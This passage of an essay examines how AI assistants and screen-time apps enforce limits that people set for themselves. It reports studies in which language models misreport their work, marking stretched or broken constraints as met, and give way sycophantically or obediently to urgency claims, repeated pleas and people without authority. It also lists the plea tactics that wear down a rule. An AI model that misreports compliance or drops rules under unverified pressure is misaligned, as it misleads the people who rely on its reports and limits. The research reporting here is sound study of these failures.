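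Bénabou and Tirole extend their model to cover excuses. Resisting is harder on some days than others, and a flexible rule lets the person give in on the hard days. Such a rule can survive if the person has enough confidence and can later tell a good excuse from a convenient one. If they can't tell, the rule breaks down. They may then give in on ordinary days too, or become so afraid of looking weak to themselves that they refuse even sensible exceptions. Bénabou and Tirole use the second pattern to explain workaholics and misers. They also cite the psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues, who argue that zero-tolerance rules can backfire because people who break them once may give up trying.

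An AI assistant could help by writing down the reason for an exception when the person makes it. A note such as "Watched the lecture set for Wednesday's exam" is harder to reinterpret a week later than a vague memory of having had a good reason. The note is less useful if the assistant only records what the person says, but the assistant can sometimes check which video they watched.

Some evidence suggests that people want exceptions they have planned in advance. In experiments by Kivetz and Simonson, which Bénabou and Tirole describe, participants chose the prize they would get if they won a lottery. About a quarter chose a treat, such as a massage or a gourmet meal, over cash of equal or greater value, explaining that they would have spent the cash on something sensible, like the rent. When the alternative to cash was grocery credit, only 8% chose the credit.

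It is less clear whether planned exceptions help people keep to a limit. Some habit-tracking programs give users "cheat points" to spend on departures from a goal, or "streak freezes" that preserve a run of successful days when they miss one. Kovacs and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that such features can make a program more enjoyable and stop people abandoning it after a lapse. But a program can keep more of its users even if each of them breaks the rule more often.

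Bénabou and Tirole's model shows why a streak freeze could help or hurt. It makes a lapse less damaging, which should help the person try again, but also gives them less reason to fear one beforehand. A free evening fixed on Sunday avoids much of this problem, since the person can't claim it in response to a craving. A token they can use whenever they like is much closer to an ordinary lapse, particularly if they always use it on Monday.

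### Study mode and deleted instructions

Study mode, ChatGPT's tutoring mode, is easier to turn off than most limits people can set through an AI assistant. OpenAI presented this as an advantage when it launched the mode. According to OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, a student on a computer can turn it off by placing the cursor next to the word "Study" in the message box and pressing Backspace, which takes less effort than typing a plea to the assistant.

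A student also normally has to select study mode again in each new conversation, whereas HabitLab keeps running until somebody turns it down or uninstalls it. Study mode isn't available in Temporary Chats (conversations that ChatGPT doesn't save to the user's history), custom versions of ChatGPT or Projects (folders of related work). OpenAI warns that even when study mode is on, it sometimes gives a direct answer.

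Since August 2026, ChatGPT for Teens, the default version for users OpenAI believes are under 18, has offered a schedule called Study Hours that turns study mode on at set times. Engadget's *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* reports that teenagers can set the hours themselves or a parent can do it through a linked account. Teenagers then don't have to choose study mode again each evening. But OpenAI applies the schedule only to new conversations, so a teenager can carry on without study mode in one they started that afternoon.

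Some universities and schools can require study mode in ordinary conversations, in which case the button to select it disappears. OpenAI's help page describes no way for an adult to lock the mode on for themselves, for example until an exam.

The most useful figures would be how many students turn study mode off and how many turn it back on, but neither OpenAI's launch announcement nor its help page gives them. Lauren Jonas, the company's head of youth and families, told Engadget that randomised trials of study mode had found gains in performance, but declined to share the numbers. Those gains may not carry over to ordinary use if students in the trials couldn't turn the mode off. HabitLab's 73% is a reason to expect some drift, but its users were mostly men trying to spend less time on sites like Facebook and YouTube, and students facing an exam may behave quite differently.

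Deleting a standing instruction goes further than switching off study mode, because it can also remove the reminder that there was ever a limit. HabitLab kept showing users the question after they had stopped choosing interventions, which gave them repeated chances to start again. An assistant could likewise ask every so often whether the person wants the rule back. ChatGPT for Teens already does something similar by suggesting study mode when it detects that a user is trying to skip their homework.

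The best time to ask about future limits may be when the person turns the current one off. On Tuesday night they want to watch the videos now but still think watching them tomorrow is a bad idea, so the assistant could remove the rule for the evening and ask what they want for Wednesday. Kovacs and colleagues recommend asking about future difficulty in this way, since a choice about another day is less affected by the temptation of the moment. The person could still delete that rule on Wednesday.

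## Talking the assistant out of the rule

The person can also leave Sunday's instruction in place and ask the assistant to make an exception tonight. The assistant reads this request the same way it reads the rule, and has to base its answer on both.

### How a conversational enforcer works

A language model has no separate store of rules that it must obey. It writes each reply on the basis of one long text, called its context, which usually contains the developer's instructions, anything the program has saved about the user, and the conversation so far. A self-set limit is a few sentences somewhere in that text. If all goes well, five things happen between Sunday's request and Tuesday's answer:

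1. The assistant saves the limit as text, with any conditions the person attached to it.
2. On Tuesday, the program that runs the assistant copies this text into the model's context.
3. The plea arrives in the same context, as a newer message from the same person.
4. The model weighs the plea against the limit.
5. The model answers. If it agrees to an exception, it also calls an unlock function, a command that makes the program open the site.

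Even if a user persuades the assistant to issue the unlock command, a program can check other conditions, such as the time of day, before carrying it out. No such command is involved when the limit is on what the assistant writes. If a student has asked for hints only and the assistant writes the essay, the reply itself breaks the limit.

Pleas come in a few general kinds, and each depends on something the assistant may not know.

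| Kind of plea | What the person claims | What the assistant would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Something will go wrong unless the limit is lifted now | Whether the deadline exists and whether the site would help them meet it |
| Redefinition | What they want isn't what the limit was about | What they meant on Sunday |
| "Just this once" | One exception won't affect the rest of the plan | How many exceptions they have already had |
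| Change of mind | They no longer want the limit | Whether they will still think so tomorrow |

### A rule that never reaches the model

An assistant may agree to a limit and never record it, so the user can later break the limit without having to argue. *Empty Commitments* (2026) documents the same fault with reminders. Models in its tests had a scheduling tool and could keep a promise to remind someone at 9 am only by calling it. Excluding replies that mainly asked the user for missing details, 7.6% of the promises that needed a call came without one.

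Saving the limit doesn't help if the program fails to load it. A new conversation may start without the saved text. In a long conversation, the program may summarise older messages and leave the limit out of the summary. Either way, the model receives what looks like an ordinary request to open a video site, and the person may wrongly conclude that they talked it out of the rule.

Models also fail to keep promises that are still in their context. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in a simulated workplace chat, using 1,440 scripted episodes. In each one, a team member asked the assistant to do something once a condition held, such as booking a room when the agenda was final, and the assistant agreed. When nobody cancelled the request, models given no special instructions about cancellations still failed to carry it out 8% to 64% of the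 time, depending on the model. Some of these failures came from one badly specified task, in which the requester asked for an announcement but never supplied the text. A limit on weekday evenings has the same form, since the assistant agrees now and has to act later, when a condition comes true.

### When the newer message replaces the older one

Suppose a user sets a limit on Sunday and asks the assistant to drop it on Tuesday, while the original instruction is still in its context. Wei and colleagues describe the usual way to handle conflicting instructions, which is to rank them by source, so that a developer's instructions outweigh a user's. Here both instructions come from the same user, so the ranking doesn't determine which one the assistant should follow.

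For promises, Wei and colleagues propose testing instead whether the speaker has the standing to cancel. The person who asked for the promise can cancel it, and so can anyone that person or the operator's policy authorises. A manager can't cancel it merely by being senior. Under this rule, someone who asked on Sunday to be kept off a site can release the assistant on Tuesday, because the promise was made to them.

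The larger models mostly dropped the task when the requester cancelled, and Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-6.1-sol did so every time the requester directly told them to. Without a policy on cancellations, each of the six models checked whether the requester really meant it in at most 3% of runs. That is sensible for a meeting room booking, but the person who asked for the video limit was trying to protect themselves from a later change of mind. A model that handles workplace promises perfectly would therefore drop the limit the first time that person clearly asked.

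Smaller models had the opposite fault. When the requester cancelled a task, Qwen3.5-9B still carried it out in 69% of runs, typically after acknowledging the cancellation. An assistant built on such a model might agree to an exception but keep blocking the site. It would be just as likely to ignore a change the user had carefully considered, even though its behavior could look like firmness.

Recent messages strongly influenced the models even when the sender had no authority. In one set of episodes, the requester cancelled and a colleague then told the assistant to go ahead. Five of the six models acted on the colleague's message in at least 67% of runs, while gpt-6.1-sol did so in 8%.

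Written terms can change this, at least for larger models. When Wei and colleagues added a paragraph explaining who could cancel a request, Qwen3.8-27B dropped a task at the word of someone without that authority in 21% of runs, down from 64%. For gpt-6.1-sol the share fell from 28% to 1%. Someone setting a limit on Sunday could write terms too, for instance that requests made after six in the evening don't count. But the policy in the experiment distinguished between people, and the chat labelled every message with its sender. Here the same person writes on both Sunday and Tuesday, so the terms would have to refer to the time or the reason, which the experiment didn't test.

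Keeping a record helps only if the model records the right things in it. Wei and colleagues gave five of the models a ledger for noting each promise and whether it was still open. Without the policy, the models recorded cancellations by people who had no right to make them as valid in 42% to 85% of runs. With both the ledger and the policy, gpt-6-luna handled 83% of cases correctly, compared with 49% with the policy alone. An assistant with long-term memory could make a similar mistake if a person asks for one evening off and it notes that they no longer want the limit. That note would do as much damage as deleting the instruction. It would be safer to record the exception separately, with an end date, and leave the limit marked as open.

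### Stretching the rule

A person can avoid challenging a rule directly by redefining what it covers. Someone who has banned videos may say that a documentary is really research, and a student who has set a hints-only limit may ask for a worked example that is actually a problem from tonight's homework. Such requests are sometimes justified, because few people foresee every case when they write a rule. The assistant has to work out what the limit was for, and the person asking stands to gain from a narrow reading.

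Models can also stretch a rule that nobody has asked them to reinterpret. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, gave seven models 38 research briefs, each with five to eight firm constraints, such as a budget. Over six turns, a scripted user asked the model to improve its proposal, for example by making it more novel or adding a component. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model in a side conversation to restate the original brief.

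The models restated the constraints almost perfectly, with 97% accuracy on the last check, but their final proposals often failed to respect them. When Claude Opus 4.6 judged the proposals, the share that stretched or broke at least one constraint ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. When GPT-5.4 was the judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%. The rates depend heavily on the judge, but both judges found that pressure made adherence worse. Most of the failures Opus found were stretches, not outright violations. Human raters were stricter and found an outright violation in 36.6% of the proposals written under pressure, compared with 7.7% of those written in a single turn.

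The models' final checklists included 229 stretched or broken constraints, and the models marked 223 of them as met. Asking an assistant whether it is still applying a limit is therefore a poor way to find out.

Nobody in Kruthof's experiment wanted a constraint dropped, so it doesn't test pleas to drop one. The closest case is a student who keeps asking a tutor for a slightly fuller hint. No single request breaks the rule, but the tutor may end up giving the whole solution and still call it a hint. Reminders may be only a partial remedy. When Kruthof made the models go back over the brief twice during the conversation, Qwen3-235B's failure rate fell from 55.4% to 36.0%, but Llama's fell only from 93.4% to 92.1%.

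The form of the limit may matter too. Models failed to satisfy 2.5% of the prohibitions in the briefs but 19.8% of the limits on resources, which suggests that an assistant would keep to "no videos on weekday evenings" more reliably than to "thirty minutes a day". This is weak evidence, because a model sorted the constraints into types and Kruthof didn't vary the type while holding the rest of the brief fixed.

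The evidence about wording is better. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant and choose a supplier of printer toner. The models' instructions referred to an environmental regulation on purchases above $1,000. When the instructions said that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers, ten of the twelve models chose one every time. When they said only that a regulation on such purchases existed, compliant choices fell from 100% to 60% for Grok 4.1 Fast and to 32% for Gemma 4. By the same logic, "I'd like to watch less during the week" is probably a much weaker limit than "Don't open the site on weekday evenings", even if the person means the same by both.

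Mentioning a penalty could backfire as well. Gemini 3 Flash always followed the plain command, but only 34% of the time when the text added that a small fine was possible but unlikely. Okamoto and colleagues think the fine led the model to treat the prohibition as a cost to weigh against the savings. If someone tells their assistant that they will give £2 to charity each time they break their limit, the assistant might likewise treat the £2 as the price of an evening's videos.

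### Reasons the assistant can't check

Urgency was the most effective kind of pressure in the same experiment. Okamoto and colleagues compared nine tactics an employee might use, including appeals to cost, claims that a manager had given permission, and assurances that other firms ignored the rule. They placed the regulation among the developer's instructions, where it should have outranked anything the employee wrote.

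The hardest test combined the mildly worded regulation with a small, unlikely fine. Without pressure from the employee, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash still chose a certified supplier at least 84% of the time. When the employee mentioned a deadline, GPT-OSS did so 9% of the time, Qwen never did, and no other model exceeded 8%. Some of the other models rarely chose a certified supplier even without pressure. Grok, for instance, did so 8% of the time.

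Okamoto and colleagues then added an instruction to follow all laws and regulations regardless of what the user asked. Under a deadline, this brought Qwen's compliance back to 100% and GPT-OSS's to 45%, but three models still never complied. GPT-OSS did much better when the employee simply announced that they were overriding the rule, complying 67% of the time, while Qwen complied only 12% of the time. Okamoto and colleagues think models treat a blunt claim of authority as a challenge, but a deadline as a fact about the situation.

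The deadline may have been a good reason to break the regulation. The certified suppliers took seven or eight days to deliver, compared with two or three for the others, so obeying the regulation could have meant running out of time. Someone sensibly enforcing a self-set limit would also consider an exam the next morning. But the model has only the person's word that there is an exam, and the person wants the limit lifted.

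The percentages are hard to apply to limits people set for themselves. An employee has no right to waive an environmental regulation, but a limit on videos belongs to the person asking for the exception, so a model has more reason to give way. It also has less reason in another respect, because obeying the regulation nearly doubled the cost of the toner, while missing an evening of videos usually does very little harm. Each combination of model and condition also had only 25 trials, so a single percentage could easily be off by ten points. The warning about the type of plea still applies, because an assistant that resists bluster may accept a claimed emergency without question.

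An assistant that controls the browser could open the site for the exam lecture without first deciding whether the person's reason is true. It could then watch the screen, as Choi and colleagues' tool does, and close the site if the person moves on to something else. Someone who made up the exam would still get access, but only to watch the lecture.

"Just this once" is easier to check, provided the assistant keeps a record. Tonight's message alone doesn't show whether this is the first exception or the sixth this month. If the program puts a list of earlier exceptions into the context, the model can compare the claim with it.

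### Asking again

A refusal may not last, partly because models don't always give the same answer to the same message. Suppose a plea has a 10% chance of success and each attempt is independent, as it might be if the person starts a new conversation every time. The chance that at least one of n attempts works is:

1 − 0.9ⁿ

If an assistant has a 10% chance of giving way to each plea, independent of earlier ones, the chance that it gives way at least once is 41% after five attempts and 65% after ten. To keep the chance over ten attempts below 10%, it would have to give way to a single plea only about 1% of the time. If the assistant forgets its previous refusals, a person can succeed by repeated attempts without becoming more persuasive, which is another reason to keep a record of those refusals.

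In a continuing conversation, both the assistant's refusals and the user's pressure stay in the context. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of the truth. They attribute it to training that rewards models for being helpful and responsive, which often makes them too agreeable. Their benchmark has 500 scenarios in which another model plays the user and adapts to each reply. Each conversation has five user messages and five replies. In one scenario, a user anxious about a performance review pushes the assistant to justify manipulating the results of a test.

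The eight models tested, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, failed between 26.2% and 64.4% of the 390 scenarios designed to test sycophancy when given an ordinary prompt. The most common failure was abandoning a well-supported position when the user insisted, became upset or cited their own status without offering new evidence. On average, the models did this in 33% of the scenarios.

Pulipaka and colleagues report that 94% of the failures came after the first reply. That is partly because four of the five replies come after the first, and a model has to state a position before it can abandon it. Still, a test that stopped after one plea would have missed most of the failures.

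People pleading against their own limits often make claims that the model could judge in this way, such as that one evening can't matter or that they have worked hard enough all week. An assistant that doubts such a claim and then accepts it ten minutes later, with no new information, is being sycophantic. But a plea is also a request for permission, and a sycophancy score can't settle how firmly an assistant should refuse it. One of the benchmark's scoring rules counts overriding a user's own personal decision as a failure. An assistant that refused to lift the limit might break that rule, depending on whether the decision that counts is the user's earlier one to set the limit or their later one to lift it.

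An assistant that gives way may be obedient rather than sycophantic. It may simply have followed the latest instruction, as the larger models did in Wei and colleagues' workplace chats, without forming a view on whether the exception was wise. Clear terms for lifting the rule may help against simple obedience, but sycophancy calls for a model that doesn't change its judgement until it gets a better reason.

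Developer instructions can make a large difference to sycophancy. When Pulipaka and colleagues told models to put accuracy first, the models gave way to mere pressure in 5% of scenarios, down from 33%, but their replies became colder. In the 110 scenarios that tested whether models acknowledged people's feelings, Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 41.8% of the time, up from 5.5%. A third prompt asked for both firmness and warmth. In the four models tested with it, sycophancy fell by roughly half or more, with at most two failures of warmth in the 110 scenarios. The researchers tuned this prompt by hand to suit their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere, but it shows that an assistant can hold its position without ignoring how tired the person is.

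Pulipaka and colleagues included scenarios in which new evidence justified a change of position, and every model updated each time. This is encouraging for people with a genuine reason for an exception, but the users in those scenarios supplied evidence, and someone asking an assistant to relax a self-imposed rule may have only their word.

Further questions can also move a model back towards the rule. Okamoto and colleagues added a second turn to some of their purchasing conversations, in which the employee neutrally asked the assistant to double-check its answer. Models kept 80% to 100% of the choices that had followed the regulation, and changed many that had broken it to a certified supplier. GLM 4.7 Flash, the least compliant model, tended to move the other way. Models that had followed the rule under pressure in the first turn were also less likely to change their answer in the second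 than those that had followed it without pressure. A person pleading for an exception isn't asking neutrally, but the program could ask for the double-check itself, just before it carries out an unlock command.

### Apps that ask for a reason

By 2026, several iPhone apps offered this kind of conversation as a way to cut screen time. The makers' listings describe what the apps are supposed to do, but provide no evidence that they do it well.

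According to its App Store listing, LOCKR stops users when they try to open a blocked app and prompts them for a reason. An AI coach then decides how much time to allow, based on the strictness the user has chosen, and the app is blocked again when the time is up. LOCKR also adjusts that strictness using screen-time data, so the standard for a good reason can change without the user changing it.

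Zensi's maker presents the app as more of a negotiation. According to the App Store's *Zensi* listing, a blocked app stays shut until the user gives a "valid reason", and the AI then grants or denies access based on the user's goals. Zensi also offers "flexible overrides" and keeps a history of negotiations, decisions and overrides. According to the App Store's *StopScroll* listing, users ask an AI for permission and get feedback on whether they really need access. StopScroll has three levels of strictness and keeps a full unlock history.

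Some apps add limits that don't depend on the conversation. The App Store listing for *PhoneLockAI* describes a daily cap on unlocks, which would keep the repeated attempts in the calculation above from going on all evening. But it also describes emergency unlocks and optional "rewarded unlocks" after the cap, so the user may still have a way in. In *AI Chat Anti Doomscroll*, users list what they need to get done and the AI considers their reasons in light of that list, although the list also comes from the user.

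The LOCKR, Zensi and StopScroll listings don't explain how the AI would check whether a reason is true. Zensi and PhoneLockAI use Apple's Screen Time controls to block apps. These controls keep the app shut during the conversation, but they don't help the model judge the reason for opening it.

There seems to be no independent study of how well any of these products judges reasons. *Digital Behavior Change Interventions for Digital Overuse* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 32 studies, published up to the end of 2025, of tools for reducing screen time. Few of the tools used AI, and the examples it describes use AI for purposes other than judging reasons, such as predicting the best moment to interrupt someone or working out how large a reward to offer. Most of the studies lasted four weeks or less, which may be too short to show whether people learn which reasons work.

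The closest experiment tested a chatbot that asked for reasons but didn't decide whether to accept them. In *StayFocused*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) gave 36 students one of three versions of an app for phone-free study sessions. In the basic version, students could leave a session early by pressing a button and confirming. The second version asked them to type an explanation first. In the third, a chatbot built on the language model GPT-3 asked similar questions and responded to the answers.

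After three weeks, the groups didn't differ in the share of sessions they completed. Students in the two groups that had to explain themselves tended to focus for longer. In the week after the students stopped using the app, only the chatbot group reduced its screen time further, and the reduction wasn't statistically significant. Each group had only 11 to 13 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. In interviews, some students said that the chatbot made them feel more accountable, which might help even when the person always gets their way.

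Conversation can also change the person's mind. *MindShift* (2023), an experimental phone app, uses a language model to write messages tailored to whether someone is stressed, bored or picking up the phone out of inertia. In a five-week trial with 25 people, it cut app use by 7.4% to 9.8% compared with two simpler versions. A model can therefore sometimes talk people out of opening an app, but the trial didn't test what happens when they argue back.

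Asking what someone plans to do next may be more useful than asking for their reason. Li and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with an app called MindPhone, which used two questions when people unlocked their phones, one about why they had picked up the phone and one about what they planned to do afterwards. The researchers found that the question about plans significantly reduced absent-minded use. An assistant could ask on Tuesday what the person intends to do when the video ends. Their answer would be no easier to verify than a claim about an exam, but giving it would make them think about the rest of the evening before the site opens.

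## Whether a limit that is easy to bypass still works

A person can get round most of the limits described so far in less than a minute, by picking up their phone, deleting Sunday's instruction or telling the assistant about an exam. Such a limit can still work, because getting round it only has to be more trouble than the temptation is worth at that moment, and many temptations are weak.

### How much friction it takes

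If the person in the earlier example weights future harms at 0.6, then on Tuesday night the evening of videos seems 0.8 units better to them than skipping it. They won't bother getting round the limit if the effort or embarrassment of doing so amounts to 1 unit.

The table shows the same friction on two other evenings. On one, the person needs a lecture for the next day's exam. On the other, they badly want to watch a whole series in one sitting, and will suffer for it for the rest of the week.

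| Evening | Worth now | Costs later | Net pull | With friction of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bored and tired | 5 | 7 | 0.8 | Stays off the site and avoids a loss of 2 |
| Exam lecture | 12 | 7 | 7.8 | Watches and gains 5, minus the friction |
| Whole series | 20 | 30 | 2 | Watches and loses 10, plus the friction |

A limit that is easy to bypass still stops weak temptations and leaves room for real needs, as the person intended when they set it. But it doesn't stop strong urges, and giving in to those does the most harm.

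More friction would stop the binge, but the right amount depends on what the evening will cost later. If v is what the evening is worth now, c is the later cost, β is the weight on the future and f is the friction, the person goes ahead when:

v − β × c > f

The person is better off going ahead only when v is greater than c. The two conditions agree when f = (1 − β) × c. When c is 7, f is 0.4 × 7 = 2.8. With that much friction, the person would go ahead only with evenings worth more than 7.

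The right amount of friction is 12 for the series and 0.4 for reading a message whose later harm is only 1. Most blockers apply the same friction every time, so they are bound to get some cases wrong. Friction of 2.8 would stop this binge, which has a pull of 2, but not a binge worth 25 now with the same later harm, which has a pull of 7. It would also stop the person from reading any such message worth less than 3.4, including many they would have been right to read.

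Friction also burdens the person each time they push through it. Suppose that in one month the person has ten bored evenings, four real needs and one strong urge. Friction of 1 benefits them by 20 units on the bored evenings and harms them by 5 on the other occasions. With two bored evenings and ten real needs, the benefit would be 4 and the harm 10. An easily bypassed limit is therefore worth having if most attempts to break it come from weak temptations, which an experiment can test.

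### What happened when people could limit their phones

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) report an experiment with about 2,000 American adults in spring and summer 2020. They recruited people through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that didn't mention phones or social media, so most participants hadn't come looking for help. At the start, 42% said they used their phone the right amount, and 34% were not at all interested in setting limits on their apps.

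All participants installed an Android app called Phone Dashboard, which recorded their screen time. For a random 60% of them, it could also enforce limits. These people chose how many minutes a day to allow themselves on each app, and any change took effect the next day. Phone Dashboard warned them five minutes and one minute before they reached an app's limit, then shut that app.

Four-fifths of the group could "snooze" a limit by asking for more minutes on the same day, usually after a short wait. Everyone could also switch the limits off permanently, and about 4% did.

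The researchers concentrated on six kinds of app that people found especially tempting: Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Over 12 weeks, people who could set limits spent 22 fewer minutes a day on these apps than people who couldn't, a reduction of 16%. About 89% of those who could set limits chose one at some point that would have cut into their earlier use. About 78% still had such a limit in the last three weeks of the experiment, although nobody paid them to set or keep it.

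People also valued the limits. Halfway through, the researchers asked them to choose between keeping the feature for three weeks and various sums of money. On average, they would have given up $4.20 to keep it, and 58% would have given up some money. The researchers acted on the choices of only about one participant in 500, which may have made some people choose less carefully. Even so, demand was stronger than Laibson found in most experiments with commitment devices.

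People got round their limits a great deal and still used the apps less. If nobody had snoozed them, the limits would have cut the group's earlier screen time by an average of 53 minutes a day. The actual reduction on the six kinds of app was about two-fifths of that, though the 53 minutes also includes limits on a few other apps. Allcott and colleagues say snoozing is the main reason for the gap.

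Some of the time went to other phone apps, whose use rose by 12 minutes a day. People also estimated that they spent about four more minutes a day on the same services on other devices, though this increase was only marginally significant. If both figures are right, total screen time fell by only about six minutes a day. But people had been less likely to set limits on the other apps, so many may have been content with the exchange.

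Their survey answers give some support to this. People with limits were less likely to say they used their phone longer than they intended or lost sleep over it, and more likely to say it made their life better. The improvements were modest. Their score on a scale of addictive phone use improved by 0.08 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. Their overall well-being rose by 0.04 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

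These results probably overstate the effect of simply downloading a similar app. The surveys asked participants how much they would ideally use each app and encouraged them to set their limits at that level. Allcott and colleagues expect that offering the feature alone would have had a smaller effect. Participants also received $25 only if they finished the surveys and kept Phone Dashboard installed until the end. This gave them a good reason not to delete the app, although they could snooze or switch off the limits without losing the money. The experiment began early in the coronavirus pandemic, when most participants had more free time than usual, but the effect of the limits stayed fairly steady as conditions changed.

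### A price instead of a block

A second treatment in the same experiment didn't block any apps. For three weeks, a random quarter of participants could earn $2.50 for every hour they cut their use of the six kinds of app below a set level. They could open any app at any time, but it cost them part of the bonus. They cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%.

This is good evidence that many temptations are weak. If $2.50 an hour is enough to prevent nearly two-fifths of the use, the net pull of much of that use was worth less than $2.50 an hour. A little effort or embarrassment might have a similar effect, though the experiment didn't measure how much money a given amount of effort is worth.

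The bonus didn't detectably increase use of other phone apps, and people reported spending about eight fewer minutes a day on the six services on their other devices. But with the limits, roughly half the saved time went to other apps. Allcott and colleagues don't explain this difference. One possibility is that someone who runs into a block is already holding their phone and wants to do something with it, whereas someone trying to earn a bonus may not pick it up at all.

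Some of the reduction outlasted the money. In the three weeks after the bonus ended, people who had received it used the apps for 19 fewer minutes a day than the rest, and in the three weeks after that, 12 fewer. Allcott and colleagues explain this as habit formation, in which using an app today makes it more appealing tomorrow. In their model, each person carries a stock of habit from one three-week period to the next:

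next period's habit = ρ × (this period's habit + this period's use)

The number ρ, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the habit persists. If past use increases present temptation, friction that stops only weak temptations could also weaken later ones. The researchers estimate that eliminating self-control problems would eventually reduce use by 48 minutes a day, or 31%, more than twice the direct effect of the limits.

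The results for the limits don't fully fit this prediction. Their effect shrank slightly over the 12 weeks, to 19 minutes a day in the last week. If lower use weakens the habit, the effect should have grown. Allcott and colleagues think people may have lost some motivation, which could have cancelled out the benefit of a weaker habit. The 48 minutes is therefore best read as an estimate of how much use comes from self-control problems, not as a forecast of what a limit would achieve.

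### The missing comparison of snooze delays

The 22-minute reduction is an average over five versions of the limit. The researchers randomly gave each person in the limit group a snooze delay of 0, 2, 5 or 20 minutes, or no snooze at all. With a five-minute delay, for example, someone who had used up their time on Instagram could ask for another half hour, which would start five minutes later. With no delay, they could carry on immediately, much as with the "Ignore Limit" button in Apple's Screen Time. Each version had about 230 people.

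In their plan for the experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2020) explain that these delays would help to measure how people trade commitment against flexibility, and how long a temptation lasts. A delay can do something that other friction can't. If the temptation fades before the delay ends, people who ask for more time are choosing for a later moment, so they give the pleasure the same weight as the cost. In the earlier examples, the choices then look like this:

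- The bored evening is worth 0.6 × (5 − 7) = −1.2, so the person doesn't ask for more time.
- The exam lecture is worth 0.6 × (12 − 7) = 3, so they ask and wait.
- The whole series is worth 0.6 × (20 − 30) = −6, so they don't ask.

A delay that outlasts the temptation would therefore stop even the strong urge, which a friction of 1 was too weak to stop. But if the person still wants the series just as badly when the delay ends, the delay only adds some annoyance. So it matters how long a temptation lasts, and comparing the five versions could show whether that is closer to two minutes or 20.

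Allcott and colleagues left the comparison for a separate paper, which doesn't seem to be public yet. In a policy brief also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe it as ongoing work with Peter Maxted and Carl Meyer, and list it as a manuscript in preparation titled "Flexibility through Delay". They argue in the brief that even a short delay can be effective if temptation fades quickly, but they give no results for the separate versions and call the right level of friction an open question.

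A rough check using the published averages suggests that the strictest version, which had no snooze, doesn't account for the whole effect. People with no snooze were a fifth of the group. If only they had cut their use, and by the full 53 minutes their limits required, the average reduction would have been about 11 minutes. The actual figure was 22, so at least one version with a snooze probably worked too, unless people with no snooze set much tighter limits than everyone else.

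The same calculation can't show that the versions that were easiest to bypass worked. If people with a 20-minute delay had also complied fully, the two strictest versions together would have produced an average reduction of about 21 minutes, nearly all of the measured effect. People probably didn't comply so perfectly, but the published results don't rule out that a limit with an immediate override did very little.

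The stricter versions didn't make people quit the study. According to the online appendix to *Digital Addiction*, 93% to 95% of people in each version completed the final survey. The $25 payment probably helped, and even people who couldn't snooze the limits could turn them off permanently.

### Small obstacles and the chance to turn back

HabitLab, the browser extension that interrupts visits to distracting sites, gives more direct evidence about limits that people can override immediately. Each time users opened Facebook, the program picked an intervention at random or showed none. Kovacs and colleagues analysed about 14 million records from 14,834 users and found that visits were shorter when the intervention was harder.

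| Intervention | Median length of a Facebook visit | Difference from no intervention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 199 seconds | |
| Easy | 185 seconds | 7% shorter |
| Medium | 161 seconds | 19% shorter |
| Hard | 135 seconds | 32% shorter |

Very few of these obstacles would stop someone determined to carry on. One hard intervention only stopped the page from scrolling until the user clicked a button, and people whose tab closed after a countdown could reopen Facebook.

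HabitLab chose the intervention at random on each visit, so the differences can't be due to more motivated people picking harder ones. But a shorter visit doesn't always mean less time on the site, because someone whose tab closes after two minutes may come back for another two. The earlier HabitLab experiment that measured daily time found a smaller effect. Time on the chosen sites fell by 8% when interruptions became more frequent.

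The phone app one sec makes users wait a moment when they tap an app they want to use less, then asks whether they still want to open it. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023), in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, followed 280 users for six weeks. When one sec intervened, users turned back 36% of the time. They also made 37% fewer attempts to open the chosen apps in the sixth week than in the first. Together, these changes reduced the number of times they opened the apps by 57%.

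Those figures compare people with their own first week, not with a control group. People are most likely to install an app like one sec when their phone use is unusually high, so their use might have fallen without it. Riedel also developed the app. These are reasons to expect a smaller effect in an independent trial with a control group, though they account less well for the 36% of attempts that people abandoned.

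The researchers then ran an online experiment with 500 people to find out which part of the design was responsible. They separately tested the delay, the option to turn back and a message asking people to think about what they were doing, and measured how often participants watched social media clips. The option to turn back reduced viewing the most. The delay also reduced it, but the message didn't.

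The option to turn back doesn't make it any harder to go ahead, so friction can't explain its effect. More likely, people often open an app out of habit and will leave if asked whether they meant to. An AI assistant could do the same on Tuesday by asking "Do you still want to open this?" and accepting either answer. This would be most useful when the person has gone to the site without thinking, since someone who has already typed a plea has presumably noticed what they are doing.

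An easy way out can also make a limit more pleasant. Lukoff and colleagues built SwitchTube, a phone app with two ways to watch YouTube. Focus Mode starts with a search box, Explore Mode starts with recommended videos, and users can switch between them whenever they like. In a three-week trial with 46 Americans, the ability to switch gave people a greater sense of control, left them more satisfied and helped them use YouTube in line with their goals. These results suggest that people can value a restriction they can lift with one tap, particularly on a site they use for both work and entertainment. They don't show that the app reduced unwanted viewing, because they are measures of how people felt about it.

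### Rewards for leaving the phone alone

Aksoy, Lusher and Carrell (2025), in *From Distraction to Dedication*, tested another soft limit at a large American public university. They used an app that rewards students for staying off their phones in class. Students can pick up their phones at any time and lose only the reward, much like the $2.50 an hour in the earlier experiment.

Students who used the app could focus better in class, attended more often and were more satisfied with their studies. Their grades improved too, but not by a statistically significant amount. They also spent less time studying outside class, particularly on campus, which Aksoy and colleagues call a potential substitution effect.

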